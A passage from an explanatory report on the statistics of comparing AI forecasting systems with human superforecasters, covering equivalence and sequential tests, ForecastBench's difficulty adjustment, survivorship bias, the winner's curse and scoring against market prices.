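When a test finds no significant difference between two forecasters, they may be equally good, or there may have been too few questions to detect a difference. Lu cites as an example a 2024 paper by Schoenegger and colleagues, which found that combined forecasts from language models rivalled a human crowd's, but on only 30 questions. With an s of 0.15, a test on 30 questions would miss a Brier gap of 0.05 more often than not. Metaculus warned in spring that its own result "should not be confused with a tie". The same caution applies to the p-value of 0.41 that the Forecasting Research Institute gives for Cassi's system against the superforecasters.

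Showing that two forecasters are equal for practical purposes requires an equivalence test. The evaluator chooses a margin, the largest gap that would not matter, and then tries to rule out larger gaps in either direction. The usual test counts the forecasters as equivalent if the whole 90% interval for the gap lies inside the margin. The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because anyone who has seen the interval can always pick a margin wide enough to contain it.

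Suppose Metaculus had chosen a margin of 5 points, the low end of the benefit it found for elaborate scaffolds. On a yes/no question, that is the difference between giving the actual outcome 70% and giving it 66.6%. The bots would have passed in spring, when the 90% interval was about −4.3 to 1.8, and narrowly failed in summer, when it was about −5.6 to 5.0. Their summer average was closer to zero, but the wider interval makes it weaker evidence of equality.

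Tighter margins require more questions. If two teams are truly equal and s is 18 points, an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points needs about 700 questions, or seven seasons, for 80% power.

### Watching a ranking that updates every night

All these calculations assume that the evaluator fixes the number of questions in advance and checks the results once. But ForecastBench, a public ranking, updates its scores nightly, and anyone can check each day whether an AI system has passed the superforecasters. Someone who announces this on the first day it happens has used the data to choose when to stop checking, which violates the assumption.

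Each time someone tests the results as questions resolve, there is another chance of getting a significant result by luck. If two forecasters are equally good, a single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Testing after each of five equal batches of questions raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14%. With ten batches it is 19%, and with twenty it is 25%. Someone who keeps testing indefinitely is certain to find a "significant" difference eventually.

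Some statistical tests remain valid however often anyone checks the results. One kind uses e-values, which work like the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis. The gambler starts with 1 unit and places bets that make no money on average if the hypothesis is true. An evaluator can check the total every night and reject the hypothesis as soon as it reaches 20 units, because the chance of that ever happening under a true hypothesis is at most 5%.

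*Valid Sequential Inference on Probability Forecast Performance* (Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel, 2022) constructs such bets from proper scores and applies them to rain forecasts. Suppose one forecaster says 60%, a rival says 80%, and the hypothesis is that the first forecaster's expected Brier score is at least as good as the rival's. That is true if the event's real probability is 70% or less. A suitable bet multiplies the money by 8/7 if the event happens and by 2/3 if it doesn't. At exactly 70%, the average multiplier is 0.7 × 8/7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. If the real probability is 80%, the money reaches 20 times its starting amount after roughly 120 such questions.

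A confidence sequence applies the same idea to intervals. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) gives a method for computing a range for the average score gap so far and updating it with every outcome. With 95% probability, the range contains the true average at every moment, not just at one chosen moment. This guarantee makes the range wider at any given moment than an ordinary interval. The method allows the gap to change over time, which suits AI systems whose developers replace the underlying model halfway through a season.

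Neither method removes the problem of related questions. Multiplying bets is valid only if each one is fair given the outcomes of those before it, and 250 questions open at the same time don't meet that condition. An evaluator could instead average the score differences from each round and place one bet on the average. ForecastBench's 7-day forecasts would suit this, since each round comes due a week before the next one starts. Correlation within a round would then not raise the false-alarm rate, but the evaluator could place only about 26 bets a year.

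### Producing short questions by machine

With more questions that resolve quickly, evaluators could tell skill from luck sooner, and software can now write them. FutureSearch, which develops forecasting agents, calls live rankings "the slowest feedback loop in AI". A developer who changes a prompt today learns months later whether it helped, and by then the news, the questions and the rival bots have changed.

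Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch generated their 1,499 questions in less than a week. Their software used AI agents with web access to turn 2,500 news articles and company revenue forecasts into 14,073 draft questions. Other agents checked whether each draft was interesting, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically, and the software then removed duplicates. All the questions were due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025, and the team resolved them in January, so early Yes answers could not distort the scores.

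Resolution was also automatic. Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each outcome, and a fourth, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, also worked on the 131 questions where the first three disagreed. A human expert who checked 100 of the results found two wrong answers and two questions that the software should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimated the error rate at about 5%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Human checking averaged 13 minutes a question, so checking the whole set would have taken about 325 hours.

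Errors at this rate matter most when comparing strong systems. If 2% of events that were certain to happen are recorded as not having happened, the best forecast for such an event is 98%, and a system that correctly forecasts 99.9% will score worse on average than one that forecasts 98%. The difference is tiny under the Brier score, but under the logarithmic score it is about 4 points a question, more than the gap between bots and Pros in spring 2026. Errors may also favour particular systems, because a forecaster that misreads a question in the same way as the resolver gains from the mistake. Gemini 3 Pro had the best Brier score on these questions, 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro agents also settled most of the outcomes.

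The questions did show a difference between weaker and stronger models (Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179) and a small improvement within a single system. Breaking questions into sub-questions improved that system's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. Detecting a gap that small would take about 2,200 independent questions if s were 0.15, but s is lower for two versions of the same system because their forecasts are similar. Quick questions are therefore especially useful to developers who want to know whether a change helped. Metaculus offers them MiniBench, an automated tournament that gives results faster than its seasonal ones, though Metaculus expects those results to be slightly noisier.

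When comparing systems, the spread of resolution dates matters more than the number of questions. If questions about the same few weeks have a pairwise correlation of 0.05, 1,500 of them are worth about 20 independent ones. If an evaluator instead releases 100 a week for 15 weeks, and each week's events are unrelated to the other weeks', the 1,500 are worth about 250. The true figure would be lower, because wars and recessions last for months and so events in different weeks are never fully unrelated.

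## Is the comparison fair when systems come and go and answer different questions?

A paired comparison needs two forecasters who answered the same questions, but in most AI rankings the forecasters did not all answer the same ones. Developers release new models every few weeks and retire old ones, bots miss rounds, and ForecastBench's superforecasters answered only one set of questions, in July 2024.

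The choice of questions can affect a forecaster's score far more than skill does. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compared seven language models and attributed 85.2% of the variation in their Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. The 0.5% is uncertain because it comes from only seven models, but the gap is large enough that two systems scored on different questions can easily be ranked in the wrong order.

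Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their average Brier score by skipping uncertain ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that someone with an average score of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly. For example, a forecaster who averages 0.09 should skip everything between 10% and 90%. An honest forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.21 and would make the average worse. *An IRT forecasting model* also objects to average Brier scores as a measure of expertise because they depend on which events people chose to forecast.

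### Adjusting for difficulty

ForecastBench uses a difficulty adjustment to compare forecasters who answered different questions. For database questions, the Forecasting Research Institute fits one equation to all the scores at once:

score = forecaster effect + question effect + noise

The forecaster effect is how much better or worse a forecaster does than others on the same questions. The question effect is how badly forecasters do on a question on average. The adjusted score is the raw score minus the question effect, plus the average question effect, which keeps the result on the Brier scale. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives this formula.

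Suppose forecasters A and B both answered Questions 2 and 3. Only A answered Question 1, which was easy, and only B answered Question 4, which was hard.

| Question | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | – | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.180 |
| 4 | – | 0.30 | 0.315 |
| Raw average | 0.107 | 0.180 | 0.148 |
| Adjusted average | 0.163 | 0.133 | |

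On the shared questions, A did worse by 0.02 and 0.04, or 0.03 on average. The equation splits that difference, giving A an effect of +0.015 and B an effect of −0.015. Subtracting these effects from the scores gives each question's difficulty, which is 0.02 − 0.015 = 0.005 for Question 1 and 0.30 + 0.015 = 0.315 for Question 4. A has the better raw average by 0.073, but B has the better adjusted average by 0.03. With only two forecasters, all the evidence for B's advantage comes from the questions they share, 2 and 3.

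With more forecasters, an evaluator can link A and B through a third forecaster who shared some questions with each. ForecastBench relies heavily on such links. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the October 2025 comparison between them was, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledged, fully extrapolated through intermediate models. Each link adds error, so a chain of four links, each with an independent standard error of 0.01, has a standard error of 0.02, as large as the gap they reported between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters.

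The method also assumes that the linking models stay equally good. A language model without access to news gets worse as its training data age. The equation has no term for ageing, so it attributes the model's worsening scores to harder questions, and newer systems get credit for doing well on them. According to Dominus, the institute limits this bias by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Ageing within that year could still favour new systems over the human forecasters of 2024.

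For market questions in the main ranking, the institute uses the market's own Brier score, based on the price on the day forecasts were due, as the question effect. A negative result therefore means that the forecaster beat the market. The institute can then compare forecasters fairly without a chain of models, even if they made their predictions years apart, provided that beating the market is equally hard on every question.

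The comparison isn't quite fair. Across 423,396 resolved forecasts, Dominus found that the average forecaster did best against the market when the price was close to 50% and worst when it was close to 0% or 100%. The difference between best and worst was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' margin over the market. A forecaster who happened to get many questions priced near 50% would therefore look more skilled than they were. But the effect is smaller among strong forecasters (0.013), and Dominus estimates that the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their score by only 0.0006.

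The institute tested its adjustment in simulations where the researchers knew the forecasters' true order. Dominus reports how closely each scoring method reproduced that order, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The difficulty-adjusted score reached 0.91, Metaculus' peer score 0.81 and the plain Brier score 0.64. The peer score compares each forecaster with the others on the same question but doesn't account for their skill, so everyone's score rises when weak competitors join. The simulations included questions that were hard for the market but easy for forecasters, or the reverse. The simulations are good evidence that adjusting is better than not adjusting, but weaker evidence that a chain of models can connect 2024 to 2026.

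### The parity claim of July 2026

The institute's best-known result depends on this adjustment. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.41, two xAI entries had 0.16 and 0.15, and a Google DeepMind entry had 0.14. The p-values are one-sided, so they count only gaps in the same direction. The institute also said that AI systems had matched superforecasters on database questions in May, and that Cassi's system was the first to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

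This was earlier than the institute had expected. In March, it had projected parity in March 2027 based on the trend in Brier scores and in May 2027 based on the trend in the Brier Index, although July 2026 was within the uncertainty range of both projections.

The institute cautioned in its announcement that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that "grows less reliable over time". It also judged the results more consistent with AI systems matching superforecasters than surpassing them.

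The fixed set of human forecasts also limits how precise the comparison can become. On market questions, Dominus put the superforecasters 0.0173 ahead of the market and Cassi's system 0.0220 ahead. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.009 for each. The two answered different questions, so their errors don't cancel as they would in a paired comparison, and the 0.005 gap between them has a standard error of about 0.012. Cassi can keep answering questions, but in August the superforecasters had only 33 market questions left to resolve. Even after those resolve, the human score alone will have a standard error of about 0.007. No number of AI forecasts could reliably reveal a gap smaller than about 0.019, a threshold larger than the superforecasters' lead over the market.

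Good Judgment's objections concern the human side of the comparison. Its *Not So Fast*, published later that July, calls the baseline a snapshot of superforecasters "working largely alone, with minimal updating", and contrasts it with AI systems that keep improving. It also cites randomized trials in which teams of forecasters consistently outperformed individuals. In April, Good Judgment had complained that participants faced many questions under severe time pressure, with about eight people on each question, when even a basic commercial order gets 16 or more. The templates for the database questions are also public now, so AI developers can prepare for them as the human forecasters of 2024 could not.

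Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, but most of these points are sound. They affect what "superforecaster level" means more than whether the AI scores are right. A system that matches the median of people working alone through a long list of questions has not shown that it can match the same people working as a team and revising their forecasts.

The age of the baseline could also bias the comparison in either direction, because the superforecasters earned their margin against 2024 prices. If prices have become more accurate since, for instance because AI traders have removed the easy errors, the same margin would be harder to earn today and the adjustment favors the humans. If prices have become less accurate, it favors the AI systems.

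A comparison can also be unfair if only one side's forecasts are adjusted. ForecastBench represents the superforecasters by their plain median, while AI developers may tune and combine their outputs as they like. Metaculus describes an earlier claim of human parity, based on 177 past questions, in which the AI system scored 0.0999 against the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). The system came out ahead, at 0.0934, after its developers rescaled its probabilities and left the crowd's unchanged.

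Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system only matched the market, while Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, when the market's was in the low 90s. But the Fed makes only about eight such decisions a year, and moving from 92% to 100% on a correct forecast improves a Brier score by less than 0.01.

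A new human baseline would settle more than any of these arguments. The institute promised another superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but appears not to have published results by early December.

Metaculus collects new human forecasts every season. Its Pros have three days per question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts, which addresses part of Good Judgment's complaint. The Pro team was far ahead in mid-2025, but its lead had almost vanished by spring 2026, so Good Judgment's statement in July that these contests showed the Pros ahead "by a large margin" no longer holds. Individually, Pros would have taken nine of the top ten places in spring and, Wilson reports, six in summer. These contests are the better evidence that the best AI systems are now close to expert humans, at least on questions that resolve within months.

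Some forecasters have changed their minds too. De Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasters were now close to human performance, after denying it a year earlier. De Neufville works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, so this opinion is not neutral either.

### A score that fell while the forecasts stayed the same

The superforecasters' score on ForecastBench's market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 by August. They had made their forecasts two years earlier and could not change them, and their lead over the market stayed at 0.0173.

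The cause is the conversion to the Brier Index. On market questions the formula is

Index = 100 × (1 − √(C + d))

where d is the forecaster's average score relative to the market, −0.0173 for the superforecasters, and C is the average difficulty of the market questions resolved so far. As harder questions entered the pool, C rose from 0.056 to 0.077, or by 36.9%, and pulled down the index of every forecaster whose d stayed the same.

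| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average market-question difficulty (C) | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters, relative to the market | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Superforecasters, index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Best AI entry, relative to the market | +0.002 | −0.022 |
| Best AI entry, index | 75.8 | 76.6 |

Relative to the market, the superforecasters' scores stayed the same across these dates, while the leading AI entry went from slightly worse than the market to clearly better. Comparing the published index across the same dates would instead suggest that AI had barely improved and that the humans had got worse.

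C is the same for every forecaster on any given day, so the drift doesn't explain why the AI entry overtook the superforecasters. It does change the apparent size of a gap. Someone who submitted the due-date price on every question would have trailed the superforecasters by 3.99 points in April and 3.34 in August. Dominus therefore recommends quoting the score relative to the market, because that score doesn't drift.

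### Entries that drop out of sight

Survivorship bias is the error of judging only from the cases that remain after others dropped out for reasons tied to their results. It is familiar from studies of mutual funds, such as the 1996 work by the finance researchers Gruber and Blake that Paleka and colleagues cite. Fund companies tend to close funds that do badly or merge them into better ones. Suppose 100 funds return 5% on average and the companies close the worst 20, which returned −5%. The 80 survivors average 7.5%, so a database that lists only existing funds overstates the average return by half.

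AI rankings are open to the same error whenever a team can withdraw a weak entry. Bastani and colleagues explain that ForecastBench guards against this by publishing each set of forecasts one day after submission, long before most outcomes are known. A team can retire a model, but its old forecasts remain public and anyone can score them as the questions resolve. In August the published files held forecasts from 572 entries, while the main ranking listed 273. Part of the difference is the institute's own test models, which it runs under several conditions.

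The files don't always include the names of those who made the forecasts. In July an anonymous entry also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and the main ranking hides such entries by default. A company could enter five anonymous systems and claim only the best one, and outsiders would not know about the other four.

Openly entering several systems gives a milder version of this advantage, because a company with two bots can usually find a recent contest in which one of them did well. Torchcast, a forecasting company, had the top three places on the preliminary ranking in July. Preseen's bots Atlas and Chestnut came second and fifth in the spring bot tournament, but by July, according to Alexander, Chestnut had fallen to 40th in the summer Metaculus Cup.

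Missing forecasts cause a similar problem within a single entry. *Handling missing forecasts*, a guide to forecast-scoring software, recommends first checking why forecasts are missing, then either comparing systems only on the questions they share or filling the gaps by rule. Each rule favours some systems over others. ForecastBench requires forecasts on 95% of questions and fills in any missing ones with 50%, which scores 0.25. For a system that averages 0.08 on market questions, missing 5% of them worsens its average score by about 0.0085, half of the superforecasters' margin over the market. That is harsh on a developer whose server failed, but it removes the reward for skipping hard questions, because an honest, accurate forecast never has an expected score worse than 0.25.

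Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores, so a missed question counts as zero, the field's average. On the 99 questions that bots and Pros shared in spring, Metaculus gives Chestnut an average of 23.16, better than six of the ten Pros. But Chestnut answered only 71 of them and ranked 15th. Metaculus prefers the sum because a high average on few questions may be luck. However, a good system that joins late can't catch up, and a weak one loses nothing by skipping questions where it is likely to score below average.

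Metaculus' software rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, so bots' worst ones are never recorded and don't lower their scores. The human interface doesn't allow such forecasts either, but a person who tries to enter one can see the problem and correct it.

Trading profits are the most selectively reported evidence, because founders whose bots lost money have less reason to mention it at a conference. Alexander met one founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and another who was beating the stock market by 25%. How much this selection weakens the evidence depends on how easily luck could produce the result. If market prices were right and every bet were fair, the chance of ever turning $35 into $2 million would be at most 35 in 2 million, or about one in 57,000. Luck alone is an unlikely explanation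 unless there were tens of thousands of attempts or the founder kept adding money.

The stock-market result is much easier to get by chance. Suppose 100 start-ups with no skill run portfolios whose returns, relative to the market, typically vary by 10 percentage points a year. On average, the best of them would finish about 25 points ahead of the market. Neither story includes the number of people who tried. Profits are also a poor measure of accuracy because they depend on speed and on the number of markets a bot can watch.

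Companies that sell human forecasts can also choose which comparisons to publish. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the prediction market on 16 races. Good Judgment published the comparison the day after the election, and readers can't know whether it would have published a loss. About two-fifths of the lead comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance and the market gave 43%. The other races that Good Judgment names as successes, in Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, were also Democratic wins, so the lead may largely reflect a single judgement about the national mood.

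### How good is the best of fifty?

Even if every entry stays visible, the top one will usually look better than it is, because a system reaches first place through both skill and luck, and the ranking doesn't separate them. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

Suppose 50 systems are exactly equally good, and each measured Brier score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of 50 such draws lies on average 2.25 standard deviations from the mean, so the winner will look about 0.022 better than it is. The effect grows slowly with the number of entries:

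| Equally good systems | How much better the best one looks than it is |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.015 |
| 50 | 0.022 |
| 500 | 0.030 |

If all 50 systems were truly worse than the superforecasters by 0.02, as GPT-4.5 appeared to be in October 2025, the best of them would still, on average, appear slightly ahead. The superforecasters have no such advantage, because they have only one entry and nobody picked it for its score. Superforecasters raised this problem in a survey by the institute, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who expected that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

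In a real ranking the effect is smaller for two reasons. First, systems that answer the same questions with similar underlying models make similar errors, and errors they share don't favor any of them. If the correlation between their errors is 0.75, the winner's advantage from luck halves to 0.011. Second, some of the winner's lead comes from real skill. If true skill varies between systems by 0.01, as much as the measurement error does, the winner of 50 will look about 0.032 better than the average system, and half of that will be real.

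One sign of the curse is that winners rank lower in the next contest. Alexander found that only two humans and two AI systems among the top ten of the spring Metaculus Cup were still in the top ten midway through the summer Cup. With so few questions in each contest, luck probably accounts for much of the turnover.

### Betting boldly to finish first

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their honest probabilities, but other forecasts can give them a better chance of coming first. First place brings headlines, customers and often prize money.

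Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster in 2023 who must answer many questions about American politics in 2025 and thinks each side has a 50% chance of winning the presidential election. Suppose 20 questions depend entirely on who wins. A forecaster who honestly answers 50% to all of them is certain to score 0.25. A bold forecaster picks a winner and answers 90% or 10% accordingly, scoring 0.01 if the pick is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The bold forecaster's expected score is 0.41, far worse than 0.25, but a bold forecaster in a large field of honest ones has an excellent chance of finishing first, because the pick is right half the time.

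A team with two entries can do even better by backing a different candidate with each. One entry is then certain to score 0.01, and if the team publicises only that one, it will appear to have foreseen the election result. Bold betting helps most when many questions depend on the same event and when the organisers tolerate multiple or anonymous entries.

Ranking forecasters on several seasons together makes this strategy much less attractive, because a bold forecaster has to be lucky each time. With one such coin toss a season, the chance of being right three seasons in a row is one in eight.

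### Choosing the winner before scoring it

Organisers can prevent much of this by having each team register its main entry before the first question opens, which removes the advantage of entering many systems. They can also publish the forecasts of every entry, including withdrawn ones, with the team's name, so that outsiders can see how many systems a successful team entered.

Neither step helps when the organiser wants to know how good the best AI systems are, because the organiser then has to choose them by their results. Metaculus uses one set of questions to choose the systems and another to score them. In spring 2026 it picked its ten-bot team by ranking the bots on questions that the Pros had not answered, then scored the team only on the 99 questions that both the team and the Pros had answered. Luck on the first set can help a bot get onto the team, but it doesn't carry over to the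 second set unless the same events affect both.

Partway through a 2024 Metaculus season, a bot called mf-bot-3 had the best score in direct comparison with the Pros but ranked only 40th on the bots' own leaderboard. Its worst forecast gave "Rockstar" a 1% chance of winning a music award. The Pros hadn't answered that question, so the forecast didn't count in the direct comparison. A developer who picked the winner from that comparison could have announced an AI system that beat professional forecasters.

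When the data can't be split, an evaluator can correct for the number of tests. Metaculus gives the example of 100 fair coins, each tossed five times. About three of them will land heads every time, and each would look biased to someone who tested it alone. Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price and corrected the results with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it accepts. The procedure sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/527, or about 0.0001, the next with twice that, and so on. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.004, far above the first threshold. It would still be above that threshold if the correction covered only the 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market,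 which would raise the threshold to about 0.0006.

Dominus nevertheless considers it fair to report Cassi's and the superforecasters' results uncorrected, because other people had already singled them out. That reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who have been the human standard since 2024, but it is weaker for Cassi. The institute singled out its system in July because it led the ranking, and most of the outcomes behind that lead were probably also in the data that Dominus tested in August. A cleaner test would score the system only on questions still open at the institute's 16 July announcement, after their deadlines have passed.

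## What does a score against a crowd forecast or market price show?

Waiting for questions to resolve takes months or years, but prediction markets publish prices for open questions every day. An evaluator can therefore compute a proxy score almost immediately, usually the squared difference between the system's forecast and the market price. Whether proxy scores rank forecasters correctly depends on what the traders know and on which day's price the evaluator uses.

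### When a price can stand in for the outcome

Let p be a system's forecast and m the market price on some later day. Suppose m is unbiased given everything known by then, including p, so that among all questions with that price and that forecast, a share m resolves Yes. The expected Brier score of the forecast is then

(p − m)² + m(1 − m).

This is the formula from the proof that the Brier score is proper, with the later price in place of the true probability. The second term is the same for every forecaster, so the forecaster closest to m has the best expected score. The expected gap between two forecasters' scores is also the same whether the evaluator scores them against the price or the outcome.

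The price is much less noisy than the outcome, because an outcome jumps to 0 or 1 while a price usually moves by a few points. For an event with a 70% chance, the variance of the outcome is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the price starts at 70% and its movement over a month has a standard deviation of 8 points, its variance is 0.08² = 0.0064, about 1/33 as large. An evaluator who scores against the price after a month would therefore need about 1/33 as many questions to tell two forecasters apart.

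The hard part of the condition is "including p". It requires traders to have taken in whatever the system knew, and that takes time.

### Which day's price to use

Suppose the price is 70% on the day of the forecast and 78% a month later. System A forecasts 80%, and system B copies the 70% price.

| System | Forecast | Squared distance from the same day's price | Squared distance from the price a month later |
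|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.0100 | 0.0004 |
| B | 70% | 0 | 0.0064 |

Scoring against the same day's price favours B, whatever A knew, because B copied that price of 70% and no forecast can be closer to it. Scoring against the later price favours A, who forecast 80%, because the price has risen past 75%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. Even if A was right that the chance was 80%, A could score better than B only after the price had moved more than halfway from 70% to 80%.

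Scoring a forecast against a later market price gives traders more time to catch up, but it makes the evaluator wait longer and adds noise. On the day the question resolves, the price becomes the outcome, so using it has no advantage over using the outcome itself. No single delay suits every question, since traders may take minutes to account for a new poll and years to account for a slow demographic trend.

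### When the price is wrong

Now suppose that an event has a 20% chance and its price stays at 30%.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Squared distance from the price |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.17 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The proxy ranks the copier above the accurate forecaster and gives the accurate forecaster the same score as one who says 40%. If the price is too high by b, scoring against it shifts the gap between forecasts p and q by 2b(p − q) in favour of p, the higher forecast. Here the shift between 30% and 20% is 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02, which turns the copier's true disadvantage of 0.01 into an advantage of 0.01.

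Random pricing errors cancel over many questions if they are unrelated to the forecasts. Systematic errors remain, so adding questions only makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking. A system that copies the market price also copies its errors, so its forecasts are always related to them. Scoring against the price therefore works best for forecasters who know less than the market, and it penalises those who could correct the price.

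### What ForecastBench used to do and does now

Karger and colleagues originally scored ForecastBench's open market questions against the previous day's crowd forecast. The first scores after each round therefore compared forecasts with a crowd forecast from nearly the same day, which favours systems that copy the crowd.

The rule for missing answers had a similar effect. If a system skipped a market question, the organisers filled in the crowd forecast from the day forecasts were due. Karger and colleagues acknowledged some might find this too generous, but they didn't want teams to gain an advantage just by scraping the market websites. A system that skipped every open market question would have started with a nearly perfect proxy score on those questions.

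The main ranking no longer works this way. Dominus went through its scoring code and data in August 2026 and found that it scores market questions only after they resolve, against their outcomes. The ranking uses the market price only to adjust for difficulty. The benchmark no longer gives early scores on open questions, but its scores are now relative to the due-date price, so a system that copies that price gets no credit.

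### Copying

Copying of market prices became visible in October 2025, when GPT-4.5 led the language models on market questions even though several newer models had joined the benchmark. The prompts for the main ranking included each question's market price from about ten days before the due date. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with these prices. It submitted the exact price in the prompt on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from these prices was half a percentage point.

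Scoring against outcomes doesn't reveal whether a model copied market prices, because those prices are accurate and a copy of them scores well. The institute found a sign of copying in the rates of improvement. On market questions, language models that saw prices were improving by 0.015 Brier points a year, while models that didn't see them were improving by 0.036 because they had to do their own forecasting.

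The institute also ran its own models on identical questions with and without the price. According to Dominus, the models' median score on the Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than the 50 they would get by answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93, so on average the models' departures from the price lowered their scores. The models had basic prompts and no access to news, so these results are weak evidence about systems that do research.

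Some anonymous outside entries stay very close to the market price. One was within half a percentage point of it on 67% of its questions. This doesn't establish that the entry copied the price, because half of the benchmark's market questions have prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, where two independent forecasters would often agree. Dominus also warns that closeness to the price doesn't show how a system arrived at its forecast. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

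A system with web access can look up the market price even if the prompt omits it. This seems to have happened in the *Financial Times* test on interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. According to Good Judgment, the system wrote in its explanation for the April 2026 meeting that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and before the September 2025 meeting it named two such trackers as its starting points.

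A proxy score would have rated a system that copies the market price above the superforecasters on the September 2025 rate cut. The market price was 92% and the superforecasters forecast 100%, so their squared distance from the market was 0.0064, while the copier's was zero. The cut happened, so the superforecasters' Brier score was zero and the copier's was 0.0064. Market prices on central bank decisions seem to leave room for correction. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* also found that superforecasters outperformed the prediction market Polymarket on these decisions, though Good Judgment sells the superforecasters' forecasts.

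If a system copies the market price, its score doesn't show how well it would forecast a question that has no market. The system is still useful to someone who only wants a good probability, although that person could already look up the price for free.

### Did 442 systems really do worse than the price they saw?

Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym, summarized the August analysis as showing that 442 of 527 entries scored worse than the price "they were handed" and that none demonstrably beat it. The code is public, and the published figures reproduce the superforecasters' index.

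After correction for multiple tests, the number of entries significantly worse than the market rose from 437 to 442. Such a correction normally lowers the count, but the two figures are consistent because the uncorrected test used a stricter threshold. It required a one-sided p-value below 0.025, whereas the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with 442 results accepted as significant, allows p-values up to 442 × 0.05/527, or 0.042.

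The headline's wording is less accurate than its arithmetic, because the test compares each entry with the price on the due date. That price is about ten days newer than the one in the prompt, and no participant had been given it. Over 3,175 resolved questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843, so some entries that lost to the newer price may have matched or beaten the one they saw. On the main ranking, 239 of 273 entries scored no better than the newer price and 204 scored no better than the older one, before allowing for luck.

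The 527 also come from the complete set of forecast files, so they probably include the institute's own runs in which the prompt did not give the model a price.

The newer price is still the fairer standard for systems that can search the web, which is the reason the institute gave Dominus for using it. These objections don't undermine the conclusion that most entries add nothing to the market. But the finding that none beats the market means only that no entry, not even Cassi's system or the superforecasters, was far enough ahead to stand out among 527 tests.

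### Tuning a system to agree with the crowd

Developers are tempted to use proxy scores when they want quick feedback on many small changes. Wilson built a program for Metaculus that automatically tested prompts and kept the best ones. It gave each prompt the score its forecasts would be expected to earn if the community prediction, Metaculus' crowd forecast, were the true probability. No prompt can beat the crowd on that measure, so Wilson's charts label the crowd the "perfect predictor", with a note that it is perfect only in this sense.

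The optimised prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored better than the standard prompt when both were measured against the community prediction. The order reversed in Metaculus's live autumn 2025 tournament. Metaculus reported in May 2026 that the optimised prompt had averaged +2.76 points a question and the standard prompt +4.71, on about 350 questions.

Luck may explain some of the reversal. If the difference between the two prompts varied from question to question by 18 points, as it did between the bot and Pro teams in spring 2026, the gap of 1.95 would be about two standard errors. The program also picked the best of many prompts, so the chosen prompt's lead would have shrunk on new questions because of the winner's curse, even if the proxy had been perfect. Metaculus suggests other reasons, including out-of-date community predictions and test questions that differed from the tournament's,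 but hasn't tested them.

Tuning against a crowd becomes harder to justify as systems improve, because the crowd stops being a good proxy once a system knows things the crowd doesn't. The choice of crowd also matters. In Wilson's summer 2026 results, the ten best bots were almost level with the Pros, but a team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by 12.08 points a question. An evaluator who used that larger team as the proxy would have marked down the best bots for disagreeing with it.

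### How accurate prices are, by subject and horizon

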